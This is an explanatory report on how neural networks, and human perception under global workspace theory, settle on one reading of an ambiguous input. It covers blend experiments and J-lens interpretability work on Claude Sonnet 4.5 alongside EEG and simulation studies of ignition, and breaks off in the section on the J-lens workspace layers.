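# How Neural Networks Settle on One Reading of an Ambiguous Input

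## Ambiguous inputs, layers, and two senses of "abrupt"

An ambiguous input is one that supports more than one reading. The word "bank" can mean a lender or the edge of a river, a well-known line drawing can look like a duck or a rabbit, and a recorded word can sound halfway between "beach" and "peach". Artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognition, often receive such inputs. A network processes its input in a fixed series of steps, called layers, and researchers can record the numbers that each layer produces. They can use these numbers to look for the layer at which the network settles on one reading, if it does, and to measure how abruptly it settles.

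In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 blends of two country names. They found that, from roughly a third of the way through the network, the model's internal state matched one country or the other instead of the blend. That switch could be abrupt in two senses, either as the input blend shifts from one country to the other or as the input passes from one layer to the next.

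### From a sentence to a stack of vectors

A transformer, the type of network underlying Claude, ChatGPT and most other language models, starts processing the sentence "The muddy bank collapsed" by splitting it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words usually make one token each, while rarer ones are split into several. For example, the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model then looks up each token's embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector), in a table. The table has a single entry for "bank", so the word enters the network with the same vector whether the text is about rivers or mortgages.

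From there the vector at each token position goes through the layers, several dozen of them in a large model. A layer has two parts. Attention copies information from one position to another, and this is how "muddy" can affect "bank". The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time; Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, associate it with transforming features and retrieving facts. Neither part replaces the vector. Both add to it:

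new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

(The MLP receives the vector after attention has added to it.) Researchers call the running total at a position the residual stream, and its value at a given layer an activation. The activation at any layer equals the original embedding plus everything the layers up to that point have added. Later additions therefore have to outweigh the ambiguous starting vector of "bank" or cancel parts of it, because no layer simply deletes it.

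After the last layer, a step called unembedding turns the activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores at "bank" are the model's prediction of the next word, perhaps "collapsed".

Models differ in their number of layers, so this report gives depth as a percentage. L0 is the start, L100 is the end, and L50 in an 80-layer model is layer 40. In language models of this kind, attention lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions, a rule called causal masking.

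### Blends, lasting ambiguities and temporary ones

An experimenter can manufacture ambiguity by mixing two embeddings. The recipe of Gurnee and colleagues is

mixed embedding = (1 − α) × embedding of B + α × embedding of A

where α, the mixing weight, runs from 0 (all B) to 1 (all A). They put the result into ordinary sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". No text could produce this vector, since it belongs to no token. That is the price of the method. What it buys is a dial: the experimenter can move the evidence from B to A in steps as fine as desired.

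Speech researchers have long used the same method on people. In *Longitudinal Changes in the Structure of Speech Categorization Across School Age Years*, Kutlu, Kim and McMurray (2025) built a seven-step series from "beach" to "peach" by replacing bits of voicing at the start of the vowel with breathy noise. In American English, voicing starts about 10 milliseconds after the release of a "b" and about 50 after the release of a "p", and the middle of the series lies in between.

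A pun or the duck-rabbit drawing is a different case. The input is complete and undamaged, and both readings fit all of it, so there is no further evidence to decide between them. People who look at the duck-rabbit tend to see the two animals in turn. With single words, it matters how closely the meanings are related. Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, separate homonyms, whose readings are disjoint ("bat", "bank"), from polysemes, whose readings overlap ("paper"). An activation halfway between two senses of "paper" might just represent what they share, but the two senses of "bank" share little, so a halfway activation there looks more like the network has not settled on one.

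Regneri and colleagues also made artificial homonyms. For instance, they replaced both "marmelade" and "structure" in a model's training text with the invented word "structalade". It is a whole word with two separate meanings, and context can settle which one applies, so it isn't a blend in the sense above.

Other sentences are ambiguous only until later words settle the reading. In "The old man the boats", most readers take "man" for a noun until "the boats" forces them to reread it as a verb. Psycholinguists call these garden-path sentences. In a model with causal masking, each position has no access to what follows, so the activations at "bank" are identical at every layer in "The bank was robbed" and "The bank was muddy". Any resolution has to appear at later positions. An experimenter who tracks only "bank" through the layers will miss it, even if the model interprets the sentence correctly.

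### What can happen on the way through

If the early layers carry both readings, both may last to the end. The model may still print a single word, because the unembedding yields a probability for each token and the software around the model then picks one. A definite answer is therefore weak evidence of a definite internal state. The same is true of people's answers. *The consistency of categorization-consistency in speech perception* (Kim, McMurray and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical listener who hears a sound as 30% "p"-like but seems completely certain, because they always give the likelier answer, "b".

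A network may settle on one reading gradually, with each layer adding a little support for the reading it eventually selects. This is a natural expectation because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes information in that stream as incrementally refined across depth. The network may instead settle quickly, representing both readings at one layer and only one of them a few layers later.

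Research on ordinary predictions, without a planted ambiguity, finds both gradual and abrupt patterns. One common tool, the logit lens, applies the final unembedding step to an intermediate layer, as if the model stopped there. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) adapted it to four diffusion language models, which produce text by cleaning up a noisy draft over many passes. The final word emerged gradually across layers in the small models, MDLM and SEDD, but appeared abruptly at layer boundaries in the large ones, DREAM and LLaDA. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that later layers replace roughly 60–80% of the top-ranked guesses in early layers.

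The logit lens relies on the assumption that all layers encode words in the same way, and Gurnee and colleagues point out that it gives unintelligible results in earlier layers where their method finds meaningful content. A word that seems to first appear in the middle layers may therefore have been present earlier in a form the lens could not detect. The separation between two uses of an ambiguous word also does not always keep growing through the layers. In GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models, *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) found that the activations for the two uses moved apart through the early and middle layers and then partly came together again.

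### Putting numbers on it

For blends there is a simple measure. Record the activation for pure B, for pure A and for the blend, all in the same sentence, at the same position and layer. Draw a line from the pure-B point to the pure-A point. The projection share is how far along that line the blend lies, 0 at the B end and 1 at the A end. With **b**, **a** and **x** for the three activations,

projection share = (**x** − **b**) · (**a** − **b**) / |**a** − **b**|²

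In two dimensions, let **b** be (2, 1), **a** be (6, 1) and **x** be (3, 4). The share is then 4/16, or 0.25. The blend is 3 units off the line, and the two pure activations are only 4 units apart, but the share does not reflect the blend's distance from the line. A share close to 1 therefore means that the activation is far along toward A, but does not guarantee that the activation resembles A in other respects. Full commitment to a reading would require that resemblance too.

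If every layer were linear, the share would equal α at every depth, so a 30% blend would stay a 30% blend. Any departure from this comes from the nonlinear parts of the network, such as the MLPs. The transition width measures one kind of departure. It is the change in α that takes the share from 10% to 90%, which is 0.80 for a purely proportional response. If the share instead reaches 0.1 at α = 0.46 and 0.9 at α = 0.54, the width is 0.08, and a small change in the input flips the response.

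Hearing research uses a similar measure. *Perception-production relations in later development of American English rhotics* uses a "boundary width", the distance between the points where a listener's fitted curve passes 25% and 75%. On the S-shaped logistic curve fitted there, the 10–90% width is exactly twice the 25–75% width, so comparing the two literatures requires checking which width each paper reports.

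Both of these measures require a pure version of each reading, and the width also requires a dial. Entropy requires neither. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, defines ambiguity as H(I|R), the uncertainty about the interpretation I that remains once one knows the representation R. Two equally likely readings give 1 bit, a 90/10 split gives 0.47 bits, and certainty gives 0. The measure extends to three or more readings. However, the probabilities have to be estimated, usually by training a second program to decode the reading from the activations, and a poor decoder will make a settled network look unsettled. Lässig's own experiments addressed the slightly different question of whether the connections of a trained digit classifier reveal which digit each output neuron stands for. A matching procedure identified all the output neurons in networks trained with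 one method, but only 38% in networks trained with another. Both kinds of network classified digits about equally well, so we evidently can't judge how ambiguous a network's internals are from its performance on the task.

### Steep in the input, sudden in depth

A response is steep in the input if, at a given layer, a small change in α flips it. It is sudden in depth if, for a given input, the change happens within a few layers. The invented numbers below illustrate how a response can have one property without the other. Each cell gives the projection share for two blends, α = 0.4 and α = 0.6.

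| Invented network | L20 | L40 | L60 | L80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep in α, gradual in depth | 0.40 / 0.60 | 0.27 / 0.73 | 0.14 / 0.86 | 0.01 / 0.99 |
| Sudden in depth, shallow in α | 0.40 / 0.60 | 0.40 / 0.60 | 0.64 / 0.84 | 0.64 / 0.84 |
| Both | 0.40 / 0.60 | 0.40 / 0.60 | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.01 / 0.99 |
| Neither | 0.40 / 0.60 | 0.40 / 0.60 | 0.40 / 0.60 | 0.40 / 0.60 |

In the top row, the two blends move to opposite extremes at an even pace. In the row below, both blends jump toward A between L40 and L60, perhaps because an attention layer brings in a context word that favors A. But they stay exactly 0.20 apart, as they were at the start, and no small change in the blend would flip the outcome.

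Only the "both" row resembles what people usually mean when they say a network settles on one reading. A plot of share against α at a single late layer cannot distinguish it from the top row, since the two are identical at L80. Distinguishing them requires many closely spaced layers. Four columns are too few to tell a jump within one layer from a gradual change across a dozen, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that skipping layers exaggerated the sharpness of another of their layer-by-layer comparisons. In Claude, the transition width falls steeply between about L21 and L42, a fifth of the network, which could be called fast or slow.

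### What averages hide

Suppose ten sentences contain the same half-and-half blend, and the mean projection share at some layer is 0.5. All ten activations may sit at 0.5, in which case the network has kept the blend. Or five may sit at 0 and five at 1, in which case the network has committed to one reading every time. Because the mean is the same in both cases, distinguishing them requires looking at single trials.

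Kim and colleagues address this problem in human listeners by having them mark a point on a line between two pictures instead of choosing one. For an intermediate sound, a listener who hears gradual differences between sounds puts the marks near the middle, while one who hears categories, but noisily, puts some marks near one end and some near the other. Their average curves can have the same slope. A forced choice between two words can't distinguish the two listeners, because when every answer is 0 or 1, the mean p fixes the variance at p(1 − p). The same limit applies to networks. Counting which country a model names will always produce two clusters, so the test has to use a graded measure such as the projection share.

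Averaging whole curves creates a different problem, because it can make abrupt changes look gradual. If the responses to three sentences each flip within a width of 0.02, but at α = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, their mean climbs in three steps and has a width of about 0.40, twenty times that of any single sentence. Gurnee and colleagues avoid this by measuring the width for each prompt separately. *Slow or sudden* recounts that researchers studying animal learning objected to group averages as early as the 1930s, because the averaged curve looks slow even when many of the animals go from naive to expert quickly.

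Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found the same pattern in AI training. They took the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset its final attention layer and output layer to random values 80 times, and trained each copy further on a mixture with 10% multiple-choice questions. One cluster of copies scored near 0% because they had failed to learn the answer format. The other scored 25%, which is what guessing yields, or more. An average score would have fallen in the gap between them. The clusters also remained when right-or-wrong scoring was replaced with a continuous measure of error. They confirmed this with Hartigan's dip test, which compares the data with the best-fitting distribution that has a single peak.

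The same mistake is possible with entropy. If half the trials settle on A and half on B, the entropy of the pooled trials is 1 bit, as though the network were undecided, even though the entropy for each activation alone is 0.

One influential theory of consciousness also leads people to look for two clusters. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, note that a stimulus exactly at the threshold of awareness can produce a bimodal set of brain responses, as if the brain tipped one way or the other. But human trials repeat the same stimulus, and noise in the brain can change the outcome. A network's layers normally compute the same activation every time they receive the same input, so the variation has to come from using different sentences or word pairs. At α = 0.5, a sentence with a threshold of 0.45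 will land on A, and one with a threshold of 0.55 will land on B. A steep curve and some scatter in the thresholds are therefore enough to produce two clusters without any chance.

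## Ignition in human perception and what workspace theory predicts

This expectation comes from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 to explain how some of the information in a brain becomes conscious while most of it does not. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, trace the theory to the idea that the brain is a collection of specialized processors, such as those for vision, language and movement, which work quickly, in parallel and mostly independently. People parse sentences and keep their balance without being aware of how they do it. But a new kind of task may need processors that don't normally work together. Baars proposed that the brain selects one piece of information at a time and broadcasts it to all of them, and that this piece is what the person is conscious of. Because the processors for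 speech also receive it, people can usually say what they are conscious of, and experimenters rely on asking them.

This functional description leaves open how suddenly information has to enter the workspace, since a broadcast could in principle reach more processors gradually. The firm prediction of a sudden entry comes from the neuronal version of the theory, which Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache developed from 1998 on. In their version, the workspace is a network of neurons with long fibers. These neurons are found throughout the cortex (the brain's outer layer) but are densest in the prefrontal cortex at the front, the parietal cortex and the higher temporal areas. They excite one another over long distances, and this mutual excitation makes the entry sudden.

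Suppose a faint picture flashes on a screen. The visual areas respond first, and a stronger picture produces a stronger response. Their activity spreads forward to higher areas, but if the picture was too faint, it dies out there and the person sees nothing. If enough activity reaches the workspace neurons, they begin to excite each other faster than their activity decays. The activity then grows without further input from the picture and feeds back to the visual areas. It levels off in a strong state that extends over much of the cortex. Dehaene and his colleagues call this ignition. In *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, a lecture at the Collège de France, Dehaene (2026) says the ignited state lasts 100 to 200 milliseconds or more. Only some of the workspace neurons take part, and which ones do determines what the person perceives. If they all fired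 at once, the result would be closer to an epileptic seizure.

### A population that excites itself

One equation is enough to show why mutual excitation can produce an all-or-none response. Let r be the activity of a single population of neurons, from 0 (silent) to 1 (maximal):

τ dr/dt = −r + S(w·r + I − θ), with S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

I is the external input, and w is how strongly the population excites itself. The constant θ keeps activity low when there is no input, and τ sets how fast activity changes. The term −r makes activity decay, while the sigmoid function S raises it.

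Activity stops changing when the two terms balance, at r = S(w·r + I − θ). The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so the right-hand side, as a function of r, has a slope of at most w/4, while the left-hand side has a slope of 1. If w is below 4, the two sides meet only once, so each input has a single steady level of activity. If w is above 4, they can meet three times.

With w = 8, θ = 4 and no input, the steady levels are r = 0.02, 0.50 and 0.98. The outer two are stable, because activity returns to them after a small push. The middle one is unstable and acts as a threshold. Activity just below 0.50 falls to 0.02, and activity just above it rises to 0.98.

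If the population starts at 0.02 and receives an input of 2, r begins to climb, because the low state exists only for inputs below about 1.07. If the input lasts for 2τ, r reaches 0.41 and then falls back to 0.02. If it lasts for 2.5τ, r reaches 0.59 and continues to 0.98 after the input ends. A modest difference in the length of the input therefore determines whether activity dies out or stays high. With noise added, repeating the same pulse of intermediate length would sometimes produce one outcome and sometimes the other.

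With weak self-excitation (w = 2), both pulses leave r below 0.16, and it falls back to 0.02 after each one. At w = 3.6, just below 4, the steady response to a constant input has a maximum slope ten times what it would be without self-excitation, but each input still has only one steady level. A plot of this response could easily be mistaken for ignition. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to repeat the same borderline input and look at single trials, or remove the input and see whether the activity persists.

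### Vowels at the edge of hearing

Brain researchers had made this confusion themselves, according to Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*. Earlier studies had treated a steep rise in average brain activity around the threshold of awareness as a sign of two states. Sergent and colleagues compared models and showed that a single state with a steep response produces the same average curve. The models differ in how much the activity varies from trial to trial. If there are two states, a stimulus near the threshold yields a mixture of high and low trials, so the variation peaks there and is smaller for stimuli that are much weaker or much stronger. (A bifurcation, in the title, is a change in the number or stability of a system's states.)

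Twenty French speakers listened to two vowels, "a" and "e", in continuous noise. The vowels came at five evenly spaced levels, from −13 to −5 decibels relative to the noise. In a pilot study, most people's threshold was −9. Each session had 160 trials at each level and 160 of noise alone. In an active session, the listeners named the vowel and rated its audibility on an 11-point scale. In a passive session on another day, they heard the same sounds but did unrelated tasks.

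Ratings near the threshold formed two clusters, one around zero and one above the middle of the scale, and in every listener the ratings varied most near the threshold. The instructions reserved zero for hearing nothing and the right half of the scale for being certain that there was a vowel. This may have contributed to the pattern by giving listeners two natural places to put their answer.

The brain recordings are less open to that worry. Sergent and colleagues recorded from 64 electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) and trained a classifier for each listener to distinguish the loudest vowels from noise alone. A trial's distance from the classifier's boundary measured how strongly the brain had responded, much like the projection share for a network. Until about 250 milliseconds after the vowel began, the responses formed one cluster that moved up with loudness. From 250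 to about 700 milliseconds, they formed two clusters. In a formal model comparison, the probability that the two-state model was the most common across listeners was above 95% for most of that period, and the one-state model did best before and after it. The early response was graded only in the sense that it formed a single cluster that shifted with loudness, since it did not grow linearly.

The two models also make different predictions for trials on which people reported hearing nothing. The one-state model predicts that activity on those trials should still grow with loudness, while the two-state model predicts that it should stay at the level seen with noise alone. Activity between 300 and 400 milliseconds closely matched the two-state prediction. Sergent and colleagues could also predict from the EEG whether a listener would report hearing a borderline vowel, without using any reports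 to fit their model. The accuracy was above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The passive session addressed the possibility that the two clusters might reflect the decision about what to answer, since reporting is itself all-or-none. In this session, a well-known late brain wave called the P300 disappeared, but other late activity continued up to 700 milliseconds. Its variation again peaked at intermediate levels, though at slightly louder ones (−7 to −5 decibels), as one would expect from people who weren't paying attention to the sounds. A question on the screen occasionally asked the listeners what was on their mind. They chose "the sound" 19% of the time, and the brain's state after the preceding vowel predicted whether they would. Seven other people who took part only in a passive session showed the same late activity, so it wasn't carried over from the active task.

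This is good evidence for two late states without a report, but weaker evidence that the late state is global. Workspace theorists had proposed the P300 as a candidate signature of conscious access, but Sergent and colleagues concluded that it reflects decisions. They traced the remaining activity partly to the lower prefrontal cortex, but EEG is poor at locating its sources, and they could not rule out that the signal had spread from the temporal lobes. In that case, a fairly local part of the brain would be switching between the states. They suggested the name "global playground" for a network that shares and holds information for several hundred milliseconds without a particular task, and that becomes a workspace when there is one.

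Later work on vision has not settled how long ignition lasts. Cohen et al. (2024) showed people faces at different strengths, with and without asking for a report. Early signals varied linearly with stimulus strength, and a wave at 250 to 300 milliseconds tracked awareness in both conditions. But a later component of the P300 and a stable pattern of brain activity, which a classifier trained at one moment can still read at another, appeared only when people had to report. Dehaene counts the wave at 250 to 300 milliseconds as ignition because it grows non-linearly with stimulus strength. That is not sufficient by the standard of Sergent and colleagues, since a one-state response can also be non-linear. Dehaene also cites a new reanalysis of three older experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues, which found lasting patterns after 200 milliseconds whenever people were aware of the stimulus, whether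 or not they reported it. This would support the sustained state that Cohen et al. did not find without a report.

### A simulated monkey cortex

Recordings from the scalp can't show what causes the two states. To investigate the cause, Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2025) simulated 40 areas of the macaque cortex on a computer, in *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*. Each simulated area has two populations of excitatory neurons and one of inhibitory neurons. The strengths of the connections between areas come from experiments that traced nerve fibers through real brains.

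Klatzmann and colleagues injected a small current into the simulated primary visual cortex for 50 milliseconds. Activity there rose roughly in proportion to the current and then fell back within milliseconds. Many frontal and parietal areas responded in an all-or-none way. On some trials their activity reached a high level after about 200 milliseconds and stayed there, while on others it rose briefly or not at all. They counted a trial as a detection if one particular prefrontal area ended up firing at more than 15 spikes per second. The share of detections rose along an S-shaped curve as the current increased. Trials with the same current differed only in their random noise, and the visual cortex responded nearly the same way whether or not the simulated brain detected the stimulus. When they applied the method of Sergent and colleagues to the simulation, they found one cluster of responses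 at first and two after about 100 milliseconds.

To see why, they reduced the model to one area with one excitatory and one inhibitory population. Much like the equation above, this smaller version has a low stable state, a high one at an excitation of about 0.5, and an unstable one at about 0.2 that acts as the threshold. During the stimulus, the low state vanishes and activity rises at a speed that depends on the noise. When the stimulus ends, the low state returns, and activity settles into the high state if it has passed the threshold and otherwise falls back to the low one.

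In the full model, ignition worked only if fast receptors (AMPA) carried signals forward and slow ones (NMDA) sustained activity through feedback. The model therefore predicted a higher ratio of slow to fast receptors in sensory areas than in association areas, which combine information from several senses. Measurements in macaque brain tissue matched this prediction, although the model was not built to fit them.

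The simulation shows that realistic wiring can produce ignition, but not that the brain works this way. Two details of the simulation do not match observed brain activity well. The simulated high state lasts until the end of the trial, or until a separate "vigilance" signal stops, while the activity in people and monkeys lasts for a few hundred milliseconds. The simulated split into two clusters also comes at around 100 milliseconds instead of 250, although the stimulus and the species differ too.

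### Pictures that everyone could see

The most prominent setback for the theory came from the Cogitate Consortium, which brought together supporters of workspace theory, supporters of a rival called integrated information theory, and neutral researchers. The rival theory ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a network affect one another as a whole, and places the main network toward the back of the cortex. Both camps committed to predictions in advance, and the neutral researchers collected and analyzed the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 256 people, of whom 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull and the rest had magnetic resonance or magnetic field recordings.

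The participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Workspace theory predicts that the prefrontal cortex will ignite briefly about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after a picture appears, then go quiet. It should ignite again when a blank screen replaces the picture, because the blank screen is new content.

The first ignition appeared in the recordings, where 123 of 655 electrodes in the relevant prefrontal regions responded when a picture appeared. For 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, a classifier could tell from the prefrontal activity whether the picture was a face or an object, with about 70% accuracy where chance is 50%. It could do this even when it was trained on pictures irrelevant to the participants' task and tested on relevant ones. But the second ignition was missing, as none of the 655 electrodes showed the predicted pair of responses. A looser search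 found one that did, but it responded earlier than predicted. The same analysis found the pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas, so the method could detect it. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, an outside appraisal, likewise argues that insensitive measurement can't explain the result. The prefrontal cortex also carried no detectable information about which face or object was shown, and little or none about which way it was facing.

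Integrated information theory also failed one of its central tests, because the sustained synchronization it predicted at the back of the cortex did not appear.

The replies from workspace theorists mostly concern what the participants were conscious of. Dehaene (2025), in the supplement to *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, suggests that people noticed each picture briefly and then let their thoughts move on. A picture's disappearance never mattered to the task, so they may not have consciously registered it. Dehaene proposes making it matter, for example by having an object slip behind a screen. The consortium holds that the change to a blank screen is a clear change in experience, which the workspace should have represented in some way. The theorists can point out that from the start they expected a second ignition only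 "if this offset is consciously detected", a condition Dehaene quotes from the consortium's published plan. That condition makes the prediction hard to refute without an independent measure of what people detected.

Dehaene describes one attempt to provide this, a follow-up study he co-authored with Lepauvre and others. Participants had to make a decision about a sound around the time a picture appeared or disappeared. If the workspace holds one thing at a time, a picture that occupies it should delay the response to the sound. The picture's appearance caused a large delay, even when the picture required no response, while its disappearance caused hardly any. This fits the idea that participants did not consciously register the blank. But this interpretation treats a delay as a sign of conscious access, and only someone who already accepts that the workspace is a bottleneck has to grant that.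 A critic could say that participants consciously saw the blank without using any limited resource.

A second reply comes from *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'*, which points out that every picture in the experiment was clearly visible, so the study could not compare conscious with unconscious processing, the theory's main subject. This seems right, and it limits what we can conclude from the result about ambiguous inputs. No picture was close to a threshold or open to two readings, so the experiment did not test whether there are two states. The result does cast doubt on the claim that every change in experience requires an ignition. If someone's experience can change from a picture to a blank without an ignition, perhaps it can also change from one reading of an ambiguous figure to another without one.

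A second Cogitate experiment does compare seen and unseen pictures. In the design described in *Two stages of processing for visual awareness*, faces and objects appear in the background while people play an absorbing video game. On a third of the trials, the game stops half a second after the picture appears, and players are asked whether they saw anything. Dehaene reports signals linked to awareness starting at about 200 and 350 milliseconds, before any question. Both sides also want recordings from single neurons, and *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for experiments on monkeys and mice to get them.

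### Degrees of awareness

Another objection comes from people's own descriptions. In a method called the Perceptual Awareness Scale, researchers have participants look at barely visible stimuli and build a scale for the different kinds of experience they have. Boly (2026), a proponent of integrated information theory, cites this method in *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* as evidence that experience near the threshold changes by degrees. If people have faint glimpses as well as clear views and blanks, conscious perception does not seem to be all-or-nothing.

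Research on inattentional blindness points the same way. This is the failure to notice something in plain view while concentrating on something else, such as a person in a gorilla suit walking through a ball game. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues found that people who say they noticed nothing can still do better than chance when guessing features of the object they missed. Daniel Simons, who ran the gorilla experiment with a colleague but was not involved in the new study, said in The Transmitter's *Attention not necessary for visual awareness, large study suggests* that the study shows awareness is not all-or-nothing. Other explanations are possible, since people may answer "no" when they are unsure, or features they never became aware of may still influence their guesses, which workspace theory allows. One of the study's reviewers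 thought the results supported a modest conclusion, that simple yes/no questions can overstate the rate of blindness by up to about 8%.

Workspace theory can account for graded reports in general. Dehaene and Naccache hold that a content of the workspace can vary in intensity, but its presence is all or nothing. Similarly, in the two-state model of Sergent and colleagues, activity can increase with loudness only in the high state. A wide range of clarity ratings is therefore compatible with ignition. Mostly middling responses to repeated presentations of one borderline stimulus, with few at either end, would count against it. Averages over many trials or people can't show this pattern, just as they can't show whether a network has committed to a reading. The single-trial data on vowels fit the two-state account better, but those listeners were rating how audible a sound was, and a person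 describing a half-seen picture may be reporting something more complicated.

### From a faint input to an ambiguous one

In all of these experiments the alternative to perceiving something was perceiving nothing. An ambiguous input pits two readings against each other, so the equation needs a second population. Let A and B each excite themselves as before and also inhibit each other with strength v:

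τ dr_A/dt = −r_A + S(w·r_A − v·r_B + I_A − θ)

with the same equation for B, the letters exchanged. Keep w = 8 and θ = 4, set v = 4, and give each population an input of 2, which would be enough to ignite either one alone. If A gets there first, it subtracts nearly 4 from B's input and leaves B with about −2. With a net input below −1.07, only the low state remains for B. One reading therefore shuts out the other even though the evidence for both is equally strong. If the evidence is uneven, the better-supported reading usually ignites first. If it is even, noise decides.

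The equation does not specify where in the brain the two populations are. Workspace theory places the decisive competition in the widespread late network. Recurrent processing theory, which the neuroscientist Victor Lamme proposed, would place it in the sensory cortex. On this view, feedback between nearby visual areas is enough for a conscious percept, and one reading could win there before the prefrontal cortex becomes involved, or even if it never does. Broadcasting the winning reading could result from the choice but would not be part of it.

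For an ambiguous input, the neuronal version of workspace theory predicts the following:

1. **Graded early response.** The first stages of processing carry evidence for both readings, and their activity shifts smoothly as the evidence shifts. It need not shift in a straight line.
2. **All-or-none late response.** At later stages a reading is either present or absent. Its intensity may vary once it is present, but near the threshold a small change in the evidence makes the difference between the two.
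3. **Bimodal outcomes on repetition.** When the same evenly balanced input comes up many times, the late response settles on A on some trials and on B on others, with few in between. This requires some source of noise.
4. **Exclusion of the losing reading.** Once one reading has ignited, the other is absent from the workspace, even if early stages still carry evidence for it. Two readings that are both present at half strength would contradict the theory.
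5. **Wide availability of the winner.** Speech, memory, reasoning and the choice of actions can all use the winning reading. The losing one can at most influence specialized processing. In people, this is hard to establish without asking for a report, and it's where the vowel experiment is least conclusive.
6. **A state that sustains itself.** The winning reading outlasts the evidence for it, by a tenth of a second or more in the brain. It should also resist some contrary evidence. In the one-population equation with w = 8, an ignited population stays active until its input drops below −1.07, although igniting it took an input above 1.07.

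## Mixed country names in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Looking for these patterns in a language model requires first deciding which layers might act like a workspace. Research on people relies on verbal reports, so Gurnee and colleagues searched Claude Sonnet 4.5 for internal states that put it in a position to say a particular word. They found coherent states of this kind only in a band of layers in the middle of the network. They then gave the model blends of two country names to test whether it settles on one country at the start of that band.

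### The Jacobian lens

Their search used a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A slight change in some direction to the activation at the word "France" halfway through the network passes through the remaining layers and changes the final activations, both at "France" and at later positions. If the change is small enough, its effect is proportional to its size, and a grid of numbers called the Jacobian matrix describes the effect of every direction. The unembedding converts a change in the final activation into changes in word scores, which show whether moving in a given direction makes the model more likely to say "Paris".

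The answer varies with the text. Suppose a step in one direction changes the score of "Paris" by 3, 1 and −1 in three different texts, while a step in another direction changes it by 6, −3 and −3. The average changes are 1 and 0, so the direction with the largest effect in any single text has no general tendency to produce "Paris". Gurnee and colleagues wanted the general tendency. They averaged the matrix over a thousand excerpts of 128 tokens, and within each excerpt over all pairs of an earlier position t and an equal or later position t′:

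J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), for all t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ(t) is the activation at layer ℓ and position t. Reading an activation h then takes one multiplication by J_ℓ, followed by the model's usual last steps:

word probabilities = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

W_U is the unembedding matrix, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If J_ℓ left every activation unchanged, this would be the logit lens. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction corresponding to one token, called that token's J-lens vector.

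Including later positions matters here because the next token after "My sister has always wanted to visit France" is probably a period, so a lens that considered only that token would be unlikely to show "France". *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, attributes most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to its inclusion of later words. The review also explains why the J-lens works better than a linear fit that predicts the final activation from an earlier one. Such a fit picks up whatever the model usually computes after it has represented a concept such as "basketball". The J-lens uses the effect of a tiny change to the activation, which doesn't trigger those later computations, so it mostly shows what the activation already represents.

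The vocabulary contains more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so almost any activation can be written as a sum of J-lens vectors in many ways. To get a meaningful definition, Gurnee and colleagues limit the number of vectors. The J-space consists of all sums of k J-lens vectors with no negative weights, where k is usually at most 25. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in this set, and the remainder lies outside the J-space.

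The J-space component never accounts for more than 10% of the activations' variance, but it has a large effect on what Claude reports. In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped its internal representation of the chosen item for that of another. When they swapped only the J-space component, which held 6–7% of the representation's variance, the new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest.

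Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that replacing "France" with "China" in the J-space changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency to "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan".

### Why the workspace runs from L38 to L92

Every layer has J-lens vectors, but Gurnee and colleagues think they serve as a workspace only between about L38 and L92. When they compared the arrangement of the vectors in each pair of layers, the layers fell into three blocks: roughly the first third of the network, a long middle stretch and a short end. Four other statistics change at similar depths:

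| Statistic | Before about L38 | Middle layers | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often a top J-lens word is the model's next word | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| How strongly the scores favor a few words | Near chance | High | Falls |
| How long the same word stays on top across positions | Near chance | High | Falls toward chance |
| Share of dimensions that the J-lens vectors occupy | Small | Large | Rises again |

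In one example of the three zones, the researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The early layers mostly yield noise. At successively deeper layers, partway through the word "crookedly", the top J-lens words went from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then to "seven". In the final layers, the top word was "edly", the next piece of the sentence.

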